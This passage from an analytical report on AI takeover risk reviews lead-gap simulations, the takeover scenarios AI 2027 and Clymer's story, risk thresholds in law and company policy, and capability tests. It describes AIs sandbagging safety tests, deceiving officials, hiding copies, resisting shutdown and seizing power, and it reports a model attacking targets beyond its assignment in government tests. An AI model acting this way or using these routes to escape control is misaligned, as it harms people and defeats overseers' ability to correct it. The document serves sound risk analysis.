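Sytsma also tested whether the follower could prevent a 100-fold gap. He reran the simulations that had reached one, changing the model's parameters from the point when the leader was five times as rich to represent two policies. "Full-stack denial" uses controls on chips and supply chains to slow the leader's research and hardware investment. "Ecosystem containment" uses standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other markets.

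| Policy | Strength | 100-fold gaps prevented with an intelligence explosion | 100-fold gaps prevented without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

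When denial didn't prevent the gap, it usually delayed it. Strong denial delayed it by an average of 1.3 years with an intelligence explosion and 6.9 years without one. Acting earlier also helped. With an intelligence explosion, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps if the follower started early enough.

Sytsma concludes that policy can do little to stop an intelligence explosion once it is well under way. But this conclusion depends on how strong he assumed the policies would be. Weak, medium and strong denial lower λx by 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06. If λx is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, these reductions make it negative in 4, 8 and 12 percent of cases, which is close to the share of gaps that denial prevented. A policy that lowered λx by 0.3 would probably work much better in the same model, but the simulations can't show whether any real policy could do that.

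### How far open-weight models lag behind

Researchers can check whether today's best AI models are pulling away from the rest, though nobody can yet measure how AGI would affect the gap between two economies. *Open-weight models* collects findings by the research organisation Epoch AI on models that anyone can download and run. Epoch compares them with closed models, whose developers do not release the files, using an index that combines many tests into one score.

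In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best closed ones, or about 7 points on its index. In May 2026, it reported that the average lag since January had been four months, or 8 points. The closed models' lead may have grown slightly, but the change is too small to show a trend.

The data also suggest that a developer can catch up using much less computing than the leader did. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148, close to the 150 scored by GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Epoch estimates that training Kimi took less than a tenth as much computing as training GPT-5, although its figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

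The lag is longer for some skills. In October 2026, Epoch put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, which matter more for a takeover than most of what the general index covers.

The lag between open and closed models is only a rough guide to the lag between countries. Chinese companies also have closed models, and the leading developers may have better systems they haven't released. Open models might do better on public tests than in real use if their developers trained them with those tests in mind. A country that downloads a good model still needs chips to run it, so it could match the leader's models but remain far behind in deployment and hardware.

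### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Sytsma assumes that automating AI research would make software progress four times as fast. This assumption comes from a 2025 forecast by Eth and Davidson, who thought software progress might become three to six times as fast.

If such a speed-up had already begun, scores might be rising faster. On Epoch's index, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 153.7 in December, and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 in April 2026. Scores rose by about 11 points a year between the first two models and 12 between the last two, with no sudden jump. But Epoch's margins of error are much larger than the difference between those rates, and one company's releases over eight months are weak evidence about the field.

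AI could be helping even if the rise is steady, because improvements may get harder to find and researchers might need AI's help just to maintain the same pace. A faster rise wouldn't prove that AI was responsible, because companies have also been buying more chips. Better evidence would come from giving similar research projects to teams with and without AI and comparing how long they take.

Even if AI made research faster, the leader's advantage might not grow, because followers can use AI too. If progress became ten times as fast, a four-month lag would equal 40 months of progress at today's pace. But if copying also became ten times as fast, the lag would shrink to about 12 days, which would equal four months of progress at today's pace, the same gap as now.

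## What published takeover scenarios depend on

A company that fears losing a lead of a few months may take risks to keep it. Humans lose control this way in the best-known takeover scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). In it, an American company called OpenBrain is two months ahead of a Chinese rival. *AI 2027* has two endings, and in the "race" ending an AI kills everyone.

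Anyone writing a takeover scenario has to decide what the AI controls before it acts, whom it needs and when people die. Readers can therefore check each scenario against destructive capacity, leverage, military superiority and the minimum coalition.

### The race ending of *AI 2027*

By September 2027 in the story, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and thinks about 50 times as fast. Agent-4's goals are to keep doing research and avoid shutdown, and they give no weight to people's welfare. Researchers find signs of this. Copies of Agent-4 get better at some safety research when random noise is added to them, as if they had been deliberately underperforming, and probes designed to detect thoughts about deception keep activating. These signs are not proof, and a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using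 the system.

Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. Agent-5 becomes an adviser to senior officials. In late 2027 it could already attempt a coup, but people could probably still switch it off, so it waits. In 2028 it persuades the US military that China's AI is building terrifying weapons, while China's AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Both countries build special industrial zones, which produce a million robots a month by the end of the year. In 2029 the two governments agree to replace both AIs with a single system that is supposed to serve everyone but actually serves the two misaligned AIs, which have made their own deal. In mid-2030, when people are in the way of its factories, the new system releases biological weapons that kill most of them within hours, and drones kill the rest.

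In *AI 2027*, the killing comes less than three years after the vote, and long after the AI has gained control. The Existential Risk Observatory had this order of events in mind when it criticised RAND's extinction study. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, explains the wait in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He writes that a misaligned AI could move against humans once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them.

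Threats play almost no part in AI 2027. Agent-5 might blackmail a stubborn official, but it never threatens humanity because governments keep giving it what it wants. The takeover depends on the minimum coalition, the people whose cooperation the AI needs. At first it needs six votes on a committee and a president who refuses China's offer of a pause. Later it needs officials to approve its plans and workers to build its factories. None of these people know what they are helping with, and the AI no longer needs any of them once there are enough robots.

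### Whether people would hand over so much

The most important step is people's decision to keep handing over control after being warned. If one of the six committee members had changed sides, the vote would have been a tie. In the other ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, humans stay in charge and nobody dies. The AI is the same in both endings up to the vote, so a measure of its abilities before the vote would give the same score for both, even though everyone dies in the first.

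Kokotajlo and colleagues expect some readers to doubt that an AI could talk so many people into this. They reply that the story would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because the officials already want to beat China and nothing visibly goes wrong. That is believable for a few months in one government but harder to believe for two and a half years in every government, especially since by October 2027 in the story, Europe, India, Russia and China have all demanded a pause.

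Real companies have since faced a milder version of the committee's choice. After several hacking incidents involving AI agents in 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for a voluntary global slowdown. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. The AI developers' support is some evidence that a real committee would vote differently from the one in the story, but it is easier to support a slowdown that everyone joins than to stop alone with a rival two months behind.

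Other critics think the world would change too slowly. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* relays a Guardian report in which Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, says that AI would need many more practical skills for such a scenario to happen and that real-world inertia would delay it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has called *AI 2027* a work of fiction.

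Murray's objection matters most for the robot economy. If people had a 10 percent chance each year of discovering the AI's plan, the plan would have a 77 percent chance of staying secret for two and a half years. If the robot economy took fifteen years to build, the chance of the plan staying secret throughout would fall to 21 percent. But by then people would also depend more on the AI, so discovering the plan might no longer help them much.

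The story also assumes that no American competitor is close behind OpenBrain. A later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), drops this assumption and adds two rivals only a month behind. Competitors might expose a misaligned system or join it. China's AI, for example, understands what Agent-5 is doing and makes a deal with it.

### Clymer's secret attack

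In Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, rival AIs raise the alarm about the AI that takes over. Officials ignore them because the companies that built them would gain from slowing the leading company. Clymer, an AI safety researcher, says the story isn't a prediction and that he doesn't expect progress to be as fast as it describes.

By the spring of 2026 in the story, an AI called U3 secretly controls its developer's data centres. Copies of U3 also run in other countries, whose spies stole them, and on hidden computers that U3 pays for. It has no army, and its rivals are getting stronger, so it can't wait for governments to hand over power. It develops pathogens through companies whose staff think they are looking for a medicine. It then tricks the United States and China into a war that uses up most of their conventional long-range missiles, and releases the pathogens two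 weeks after the war starts.

When 20 percent of humanity is dead, U3 offers governments vaccines and resistant crops if they surrender. Russia accepts. The United States and China ignore the offer and fire nuclear missiles at Russian cities. By January 2027 only 3 percent of the world's population, about 250 million people, is alive. U3 uses human workers and soldiers until robots outnumber its human labourers in 2031, and then keeps the remaining people alive under glass domes.

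This story depends on unilateral destructive capacity. U3 has almost no physical power at the start, so it needs the pathogens to reduce humanity's power to its own level. The pathogens would be useless as a threat before the attack, because governments could raid the laboratories.

The AI gains leverage only afterwards, and the concession inequality explains why it mostly fails. Russia can see that people will keep dying if it refuses, so p is close to 1. Testing samples of the vaccines makes it a little more confident that surrender would help. Other governments see no reason to trust an AI that is killing their people, so for them s is nearly as high as p. Russia surrenders, but this doesn't protect it, because other countries attack it for doing so.

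### The four months in the laboratory

In Clymer's scenario, an AI called U3 develops its main weapon in about four months, although he notes that in 2024 researchers thought the underlying biology was at least a decade away. That makes U3 about 30 times as fast as they expected. Clymer acknowledges that U3's biggest bottleneck is experiments that take days no matter how quickly an AI thinks, so he has it run many of its tests in simulation. Nobody knows whether simulation could replace that much laboratory work.

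Clymer interrupts the story to acknowledge this weakness. He says he is 22, hasn't studied biology seriously since high school, and found this part hard to write. He didn't want to rely on what he calls a "superintelligence of the gaps", but he warns that his guesses are probably wildly off.

One reader raises three objections:

- People could not make a biological weapon without knowing it.
- An extreme pandemic from nowhere would make the public suspect AI and destroy it.
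- The surviving 3 percent could not maintain the industry that U3 needs.

The second is the weakest, because the war gives people another suspect and most of them are soon hiding indoors. The first is stronger, because U3 would have to keep every worker from understanding the project, and one who understood could ruin it. As for the third, a speciality that once had 1,000 experts would have about 30 left, many of them starving. U3 might know everything the experts knew and need people only for manual work, but it would still have to keep its machines running on stored and salvaged parts until robots could replace the workers.

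### A catastrophe without a seizure of power

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes a catastrophe that doesn't require anyone to seize power. Bales assumes that for the coming decades no single actor dominates the world, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI has unlimited ambitions. These assumptions rule out the previous two scenarios.

Bales then describes a scenario in which AI causes several kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, the spread of biological weapons, accidents and lower wages. These harms make each other much worse, and together they are enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential. He argues only that this scenario is plausible enough to investigate.

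An invented example illustrates his second claim. Suppose an epidemic would kill a million people if hospitals worked normally, and a cyberattack on hospitals would kill 10,000 without an epidemic. If both happened at once, three million might die, because the sick could not get treatment. The interaction would have caused almost two million of those deaths.

He gives no fixed order of events, date or death toll. The result could be extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or a permanent dictatorship. He also wants people to take seriously "systemic disempowerment", often called gradual disempowerment. People lose influence as institutions come to depend on AI, as in Sotala's gradual takeover, and nobody has to plan it. *AI 2027* describes something similar in 2029, when leaders still appear to lead and most people live comfortably on a basic income. In that scenario,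 however, a misaligned AI deliberately arranged it.

Bales' claim that the damage would be permanent is his hardest to accept. Between 1914 and 1945 the world went through two world wars, a flu pandemic and the Great Depression, and most countries recovered. Bales deliberately leaves out ways AI might help, such as by improving cyber defence more than cyberattacks. He thinks it plausible that such benefits wouldn't prevent the harms, but he doesn't argue for this. If people can keep up with change, as he assumes, they can also respond to it. The best reason to doubt a recovery is that governments after 1945 needed healthy and productive citizens, and governments with enough AI might not.

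### The scenarios compared

| Scenario | Unilateral destructive capacity | Leverage | Military superiority | Minimum coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Kills everyone, but only after the AI has control | Hardly used | Complete over humans by 2029; the rival AIs make a deal instead of fighting | Six committee members and a president at first, later nobody |
| Clymer | Kills most of humanity before the AI has control | Used after the attack; some governments surrender | Almost none at first; grows as human armies run out of equipment | Unwitting staff before the attack, many knowing helpers afterwards |
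| Bales | Spread among many actors | Blackmail by many actors, none of them dominant | None over all rivals, by assumption | Doesn't apply, because nobody seizes power |

None of the three scenarios depends on leverage or on defeating armies at full strength. Agent-5 is invited into the armies, and U3 weakens them before fighting them. Like *AI 2027*, the coups that Davidson and colleagues describe depend on the minimum coalition, but in the coups AI replaces people who would have refused, whereas in *AI 2027* nearly everyone agrees.

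In Bales' account, all four measures could stay low for every actor while people as a whole lost control. That loss of control would be a takeover only if it ended with a single ruler, so someone watching only for takeover could miss it.

### How the pace of *AI 2027* compares with reality

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that progress on *AI 2027*'s measurable predictions was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to about 75 percent in July. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified would reach 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. AI was speeding up AI research less than predicted, and the rest of the scenario depends on that speed-up.

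Their forecasts have moved a lot. Around the start of 2026 they expected superintelligence in about 2034, according to Antena 3. By April, faster progress in coding had led Kokotajlo to move his median date for another milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). That milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than give up AI for coding.

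The biggest change came in November, when METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published a study of Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that AI had caused most of the speed-up. OpenAI's released models had shown no such jump up to April, but METR was studying Anthropic, whose most capable models were unreleased.

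Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that if METR is right, progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, which is five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. Under their own model, the chance of this had been less than 4 percent. They now expect that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company will be better off with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

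This evidence is hard for outsiders to check. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence could be read in more than one way. Lifland and colleagues also warn that they published quickly and may have made mistakes. Forecasts that change this much within a year are a poor basis for any precise date.

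Even if AI progressed at the pace the scenario predicts, the most important part of the scenario would remain untested. Revenue and coding scores don't show whether an AI like Agent-4 would be misaligned, whether it could hide this, or whether a committee would keep using it.

### What a story can show

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* by repeatedly asking what would happen next. They threw away their first version and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They say they weren't aiming for a particular ending, but Clymer felt sure of his ending before he had worked out how the AI in his scenario would reach it.

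Both methods can show that a path is coherent, meaning that each step is possible given the steps before it. Writing out the details also exposes mistakes. In Clymer's scenario, for instance, the war starts in July 2026, but the pathogens supposedly released two weeks later appear in June.

A scenario is most useful for finding out which capability an AI would need most. One way is to remove a capability and see whether the takeover could still happen. Without biological weapons, *AI 2027* could end in much the same way, because by 2030 the AI has drones and most of the world's industry, but Clymer's U3 would have no way to start its takeover. Without robots, Agent-5 in *AI 2027* would remain a trusted adviser that couldn't kill people because it needed them to maintain it. Someone worried about a takeover like the one in *AI 2027* should therefore track how much authority and industry people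 hand to AI, while what AI can do in biology matters more for Clymer's scenario.

Scenarios can't show how likely a takeover is, and they can easily mislead people about its likelihood. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break. The second group gave the higher probability because the invasion made the break easier to imagine, even though an invasion followed by a break can't be more likely than the break alone.

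Readers of *AI 2027* might think its ending is likely because each step seems believable. But if the ending required seven steps, each 80 percent likely once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all seven would be only 21 percent. Kokotajlo and colleagues say their guesses become much less certain after 2026.

An unlikely takeover story is not evidence that takeover is unlikely. Most of the details in *AI 2027* could change without preventing the takeover. For example, the vote could be 7–3, or Agent-5 could defeat China's AI instead of making a deal with it. Someone could give this exact story a one in a thousand chance and still give takeover a one in five chance, if enough other routes lead to it.

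## What tests, thresholds and incidents say about present systems

*AI 2027* and Clymer's story describe AIs with abilities that no system had when the stories were written. Companies and governments test how close present systems are to having these abilities, and lawmakers and developers set thresholds at which a developer has to respond. Most of these thresholds describe an amount of harm, or a skill that could cause it, rather than control over other people.

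### Harm levels in law

California enacted SB 53, its law on the most advanced AI models, in September 2025. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of these things:

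- give expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026. The amendment uses the same harm levels and the same three kinds of conduct in the version introduced in the New York State Assembly, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, confirms that the final version kept them. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

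Fifty people is far below Sotala's threshold of ten million. The Tokyo subway attack would probably have met it, because serious injuries count along with deaths. But crossing the threshold doesn't make a model illegal in either state. Large developers have to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and any developer of such models has to report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. A low threshold makes sense for this purpose because officials want to hear about small failures before large ones happen.

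The bigger limitation is that both laws count only injuries and money. They would count $2 billion that an AI extorted from a bank, but not a change in the law that it won by making the same threat to a government. The definition also leaves out lawful activity by the federal government, so it could miss the bloodless seizure of power imagined earlier, in which every step might be lawful until it was too late to stop the president.

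The reporting rules might also not cover an AI that quietly copied itself onto outside computers. Developers must report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

California's law requires large developers to send the state a summary of the risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months. This matters for coups because, in the scenarios Davidson and colleagues describe, a company's executives misuse unreleased AI, so a rule covering only released products would miss them.

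### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts from a higher level of harm. It defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It sets two levels of ability in each of three areas.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a threat without people |
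| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of valuable weaknesses | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without people, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving each OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

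OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it also requires them during development, and its rules require it to halt further development until it has specified them.

In August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that its model Astra was at the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that this monitoring added about 20 percent to computing costs and that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of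 its models to do so.

By late October OpenAI had a second model that met its Critical cyber threshold, GPT-6.1 Terra. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), OpenAI released Terra to ordinary paying users and said it matched Astra on a test of professional tasks at a tenth of the price per token (a token is a chunk of text). OpenAI was still using the definitions from April 2025.

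OpenAI says it set the Critical cyber threshold because a single actor could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems. This is almost by definition unilateral destructive capacity. So by OpenAI's account, two of its models have a skill that could let one actor cause a catastrophe.

OpenAI gave Terra the safeguards it had built for Astra, so only users who can get around them have this skill. As a hypothetical example, if ten million people used such a model and one in 100,000 could defeat its safeguards, 100 people would have the skill. A low price therefore matters even when safeguards work well, because it brings more users. Someone who steals the model could also run it without any safeguards.

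OpenAI also decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold. An internal group makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. A company might be tempted to understate a model's dangerous abilities so as to avoid delays, or to exaggerate them to impress customers. OpenAI declared Astra Critical even though this brought expensive obligations, which is some evidence that it did not understate the model's abilities.

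### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic sets its thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which it has revised often. The latest version in the changelog is 3.4, dated 8 July 2026. Two of the thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons.

According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary by someone outside Anthropic, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had probably crossed this threshold.

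Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns new weapons, and its wording changed in May 2026. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the old version described help to expert teams with moderate resources. A model meets the new version only if it can replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) says that the revision matches the threshold more closely to the threat it is worried about.

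The new wording sounds harder to meet. Two weeks after the change, Anthropic published its assessment of a newer model, Mythos 5. The company said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it hadn't reached CB-2. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Mythos 5 would have met the old version of the threshold. Anthropic may be right that the new wording describes the real danger better, but a threshold gives weaker protection if the developer can redefine it shortly before testing a model.

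Applying even a clearly worded threshold takes a lot of judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

CB-1 and OpenAI's High level for biology are about N from the earlier arithmetic of proliferation, the number of people able to attack. CB-2 and the Critical level are more about how bad the worst attack could be. OpenAI expects that a new threat as dangerous as the worst known pathogens could kill millions of people, which is close to a catastrophe in Sotala's sense but far from extinction.

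### What the thresholds leave out

| Threshold | Measure it mainly tracks |
|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Unilateral destructive capacity, and leverage only if it costs the victims money |
| OpenAI's High level for biology, Anthropic's CB-1 | Unilateral destructive capacity, through the number of people who have it |
| OpenAI's Critical level for biology, Anthropic's CB-2 | Unilateral destructive capacity, through the size of the worst attack |
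| OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity | Unilateral destructive capacity, though the same skill could help plotters or weaken an army |
| OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement | None directly, though it affects whether a lead grows |

No threshold in the table tracks military superiority or the minimum coalition, partly because a developer can test its own model but can't easily test how the model compares with a foreign army or how many officials it could replace. But some factors that matter for a coup would be easy to count, such as how many people at a company must approve a change to its most capable model, or what share of an army's robots use software from one supplier.

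OpenAI also lists some abilities that would matter more for a misaligned AI. These include working for long periods without human direction, copying itself and resisting shutdown, deliberately doing badly on tests, and undermining its safeguards. OpenAI's framework treats these only as "research categories", which have no High or Critical level. To get one, an ability has to meet five criteria, one of which is that OpenAI can measure it. Requiring measurement is reasonable for a rule that can stop a company's work, but it favours dangers that are easy to test. Political persuasion, which Agent-5 uses to take over in *AI 2027*, is not among the research categories or the categories that have these levels.

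OpenAI has since suggested a broader kind of threshold. *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, from the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна, describes a proposal for shared limits on the way to superintelligence. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards were good enough before passing each limit, and the first requirement would be the ability to monitor their systems well enough. To measure progress, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, as the nearest thing to a model's IQ.

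A limit on general ability would cover dangers nobody had thought to test for. But OpenAI acknowledges that a score for intelligence doesn't show whether people can control a system. It also wouldn't show how much power they had given the system, since two copies of the same model have the same perplexity even if one answers customers' questions and the other commands an army.

### When an AI would be able to take over

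Some AI safety researchers have tried to define the threshold for takeover directly. Under one definition, an AI is "takeover-capable" if it would have more than a 25 percent chance of taking over, supposing that nobody else had powerful AI. Whether an AI qualifies depends mostly on that supposition. A leading company, or a country hostile to the United States, would have an enormous advantage today if it knew that nobody else would ever have powerful AI. Current models might therefore already qualify, although nobody thinks they could take over by themselves.

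A better definition is that an AI is takeover-capable once governments, companies and other institutions might be unable to stop a takeover even if they intervened aggressively within the next few months. Delaying a takeover counts as stopping it, because otherwise even a very effective intervention would fail the test if someone could build the same AI again ten years later.

This definition fits the published scenarios well. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 isn't takeover-capable when the committee votes, because it can still be shut down, as happens in one of the scenario's two endings. In the other ending, its successor is in the armies and factories by 2029, and shutting it down no longer works. Clymer's U3 might already qualify before it has any robots, since it has hidden copies in several countries and needs only months to finish its pathogens.

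The same AI could be takeover-capable in one world and not in another. Suppose an AI needs four months to put itself beyond anyone's control. It is takeover-capable if governments need six months to find it and switch it off, but not if they need only two. Governments could therefore raise the threshold by preparing, even if the AI stays the same.

Another approach replaces the single threshold with two practical ones. A model would cross the first if its theft now would at least double the chance of an AI-assisted takeover, assuming developers kept all their later models secure. It would cross the second if developers taking six months longer to learn which power-seeking systems were too dangerous to use would at least double that chance. A company could use these thresholds to decide when to spend more on security or be more careful about what it releases. But someone would have to estimate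 the probability of takeover with and without the theft or delay, and an error in either estimate could move the ratio above or below two.

No test measures any of these thresholds. The best evidence about the second definition comes from what developers have managed to stop. РБК-Україна reports that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most powerful models in September 2026, which suggests that the company could still intervene. This evidence is limited because an AI might obey people only until it no longer has to, as Agent-5 does in the *AI 2027* scenario.

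### TakeOverBench

In January 2026 the Existential Risk Observatory and the campaign group PauseAI launched TakeOverBench, a website that tracks test scores relevant to takeover. It uses a list of nine dangerous capabilities from a 2023 paper, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, and matches them with four takeover scenarios (Otto, 2026, *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*).

| Scenario | Some of the capabilities it needs | Closest measure |
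|---|---|---|
| An AI uses weapons of mass destruction | Cyber-offence, long-horizon planning, self-proliferation, awareness of its own situation | Unilateral destructive capacity |
| An AI uses persuasion and manipulation | The same four, and two more | Minimum coalition |
| An AI improves itself | AI development | None directly |
| AIs in powerful positions collude | Long-horizon planning, political strategy, awareness of their own situation | Minimum coalition |

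The last column is not from the website. It shows that the scenarios cover the minimum coalition, which the legal and company thresholds mostly leave out. The scenarios do not cover coups by people who use loyal AI.

On most of the tests, a score of 100 percent means that the model answered every question correctly. A perfect score on any of them doesn't mean that an AI could take over, and Otto says that nobody knows how much of each capability a takeover would require. Many of the tests also have no published results for the latest models. The website's literature reviewer took scores from public leaderboards and developers' own reports, and noted that Anthropic's models appear often partly because Anthropic publishes more.

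High scores on most capabilities can also mislead if a plan needs all of them. The scenario with weapons of mass destruction lists seven. An AI that scored 90 percent on six of them and zero on the seventh would average 77 percent, but the plan would still fail if the seventh was essential. The self-improvement scenario lists too few capabilities. It includes only AI development, but an AI that had made itself much smarter would still need some of the other capabilities to get control of anything.

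### The 40-hour warning level

TakeOverBench's scores can be arbitrary, as its scale for METR's time horizon shows. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes half the time. At launch, the website counted a horizon of 8 hours as 100 percent. In the comments on the announcement, the METR researcher Thomas Kwa objected that METR didn't consider 8 hours enough autonomy for a takeover and used 40 hours as its working lower bound. A week later the website switched to 40 hours. A model with a 16-hour horizon would have scored 200 percent on the old scale but scores 40 percent on the new one.

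When someone asked Kwa whether METR had an official view on this, he softened his claim. He called 40 hours "an initial guess at a warning threshold" for AI systems that copy themselves and operate independently, and for a tenfold speed-up of AI research. He didn't know exactly why METR had chosen that number, but he pointed out that people can't usually start a viable company with a plan that takes only a week of work. An AI that did something similar while evading detection would have to use advantages that people lack and overcome weaknesses such as poor performance against opponents.

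METR's measurements are now close to a horizon of 40 hours, and may be past it. In May 2026, METR reported that an early version of Mythos Preview, tested in March, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Going from 16 to 40 hours takes about 1.3 doublings. If horizons double every four months, as several 2026 estimates suggest, the best models would have reached 40 hours around August 2026.

METR considers measurements of time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and in June it called its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol not robust. A horizon is easiest to measure when a model succeeds at most of the short tasks and fails most of the long ones. If the model also succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends on how researchers extend the curve beyond their data. Their assumptions affect estimates of shorter horizons too. In March 2026, a correction to METR's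 method lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent.

Even a reliably measured 40-hour horizon would fall far short of showing that an AI could take over. The AI would still fail half of its week-long tasks. If a plan had five such stages and any failure would expose it, the AI would have about a 3 percent chance of completing all five. To have an even chance, it would need to succeed at each stage about 87 percent of the time. METR's tasks are also mostly software work, where nobody is trying to stop the model.

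A model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete on its own, is more useful as a warning than as a measure of the takeover threat. A model that can't complete a day's work without help can't run a secret operation for months. Until recently, this was a good reason to think that AI systems posed no threat of takeover, but it is no longer a strong one.

### Breaking into a simulated network

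Hacking tests come closer to something an AI or a small group might do in a takeover. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps and ends with full control. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. The model succeeded in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

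With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be from about 7 to 65 percent. The network also had no defenders to notice an intruder and lock it out. AISI's result is good evidence that a model can carry out a long attack on a weakly defended network without help, but little evidence of whether it could do so on a well-defended one. The result still matters for a coup, because plotters may need to cut a government off from its army for only a few hours.

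A later AISI test examined what a model chooses to do as well as what it can do. AISI ran an early version of Astra with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, the model, without being asked, attacked targets outside its assignment through a supplier and succeeded in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

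Going beyond an assignment is more worrying than scoring high on one, because an AI that takes over would have to exceed its instructions at some point. But a model might do so only to finish the assignment, without wanting power, and this one may have treated the exercise as a game in which anything was allowed.

### A trial with 153 novices

The failure of Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks left open whether the cult lacked written knowledge or practical skill. Hong and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether AI can supply what novices lack. In the summer of 2025 they randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models or only the internet. Everyone then attempted the same laboratory tasks, which together resembled the work needed to produce a virus.

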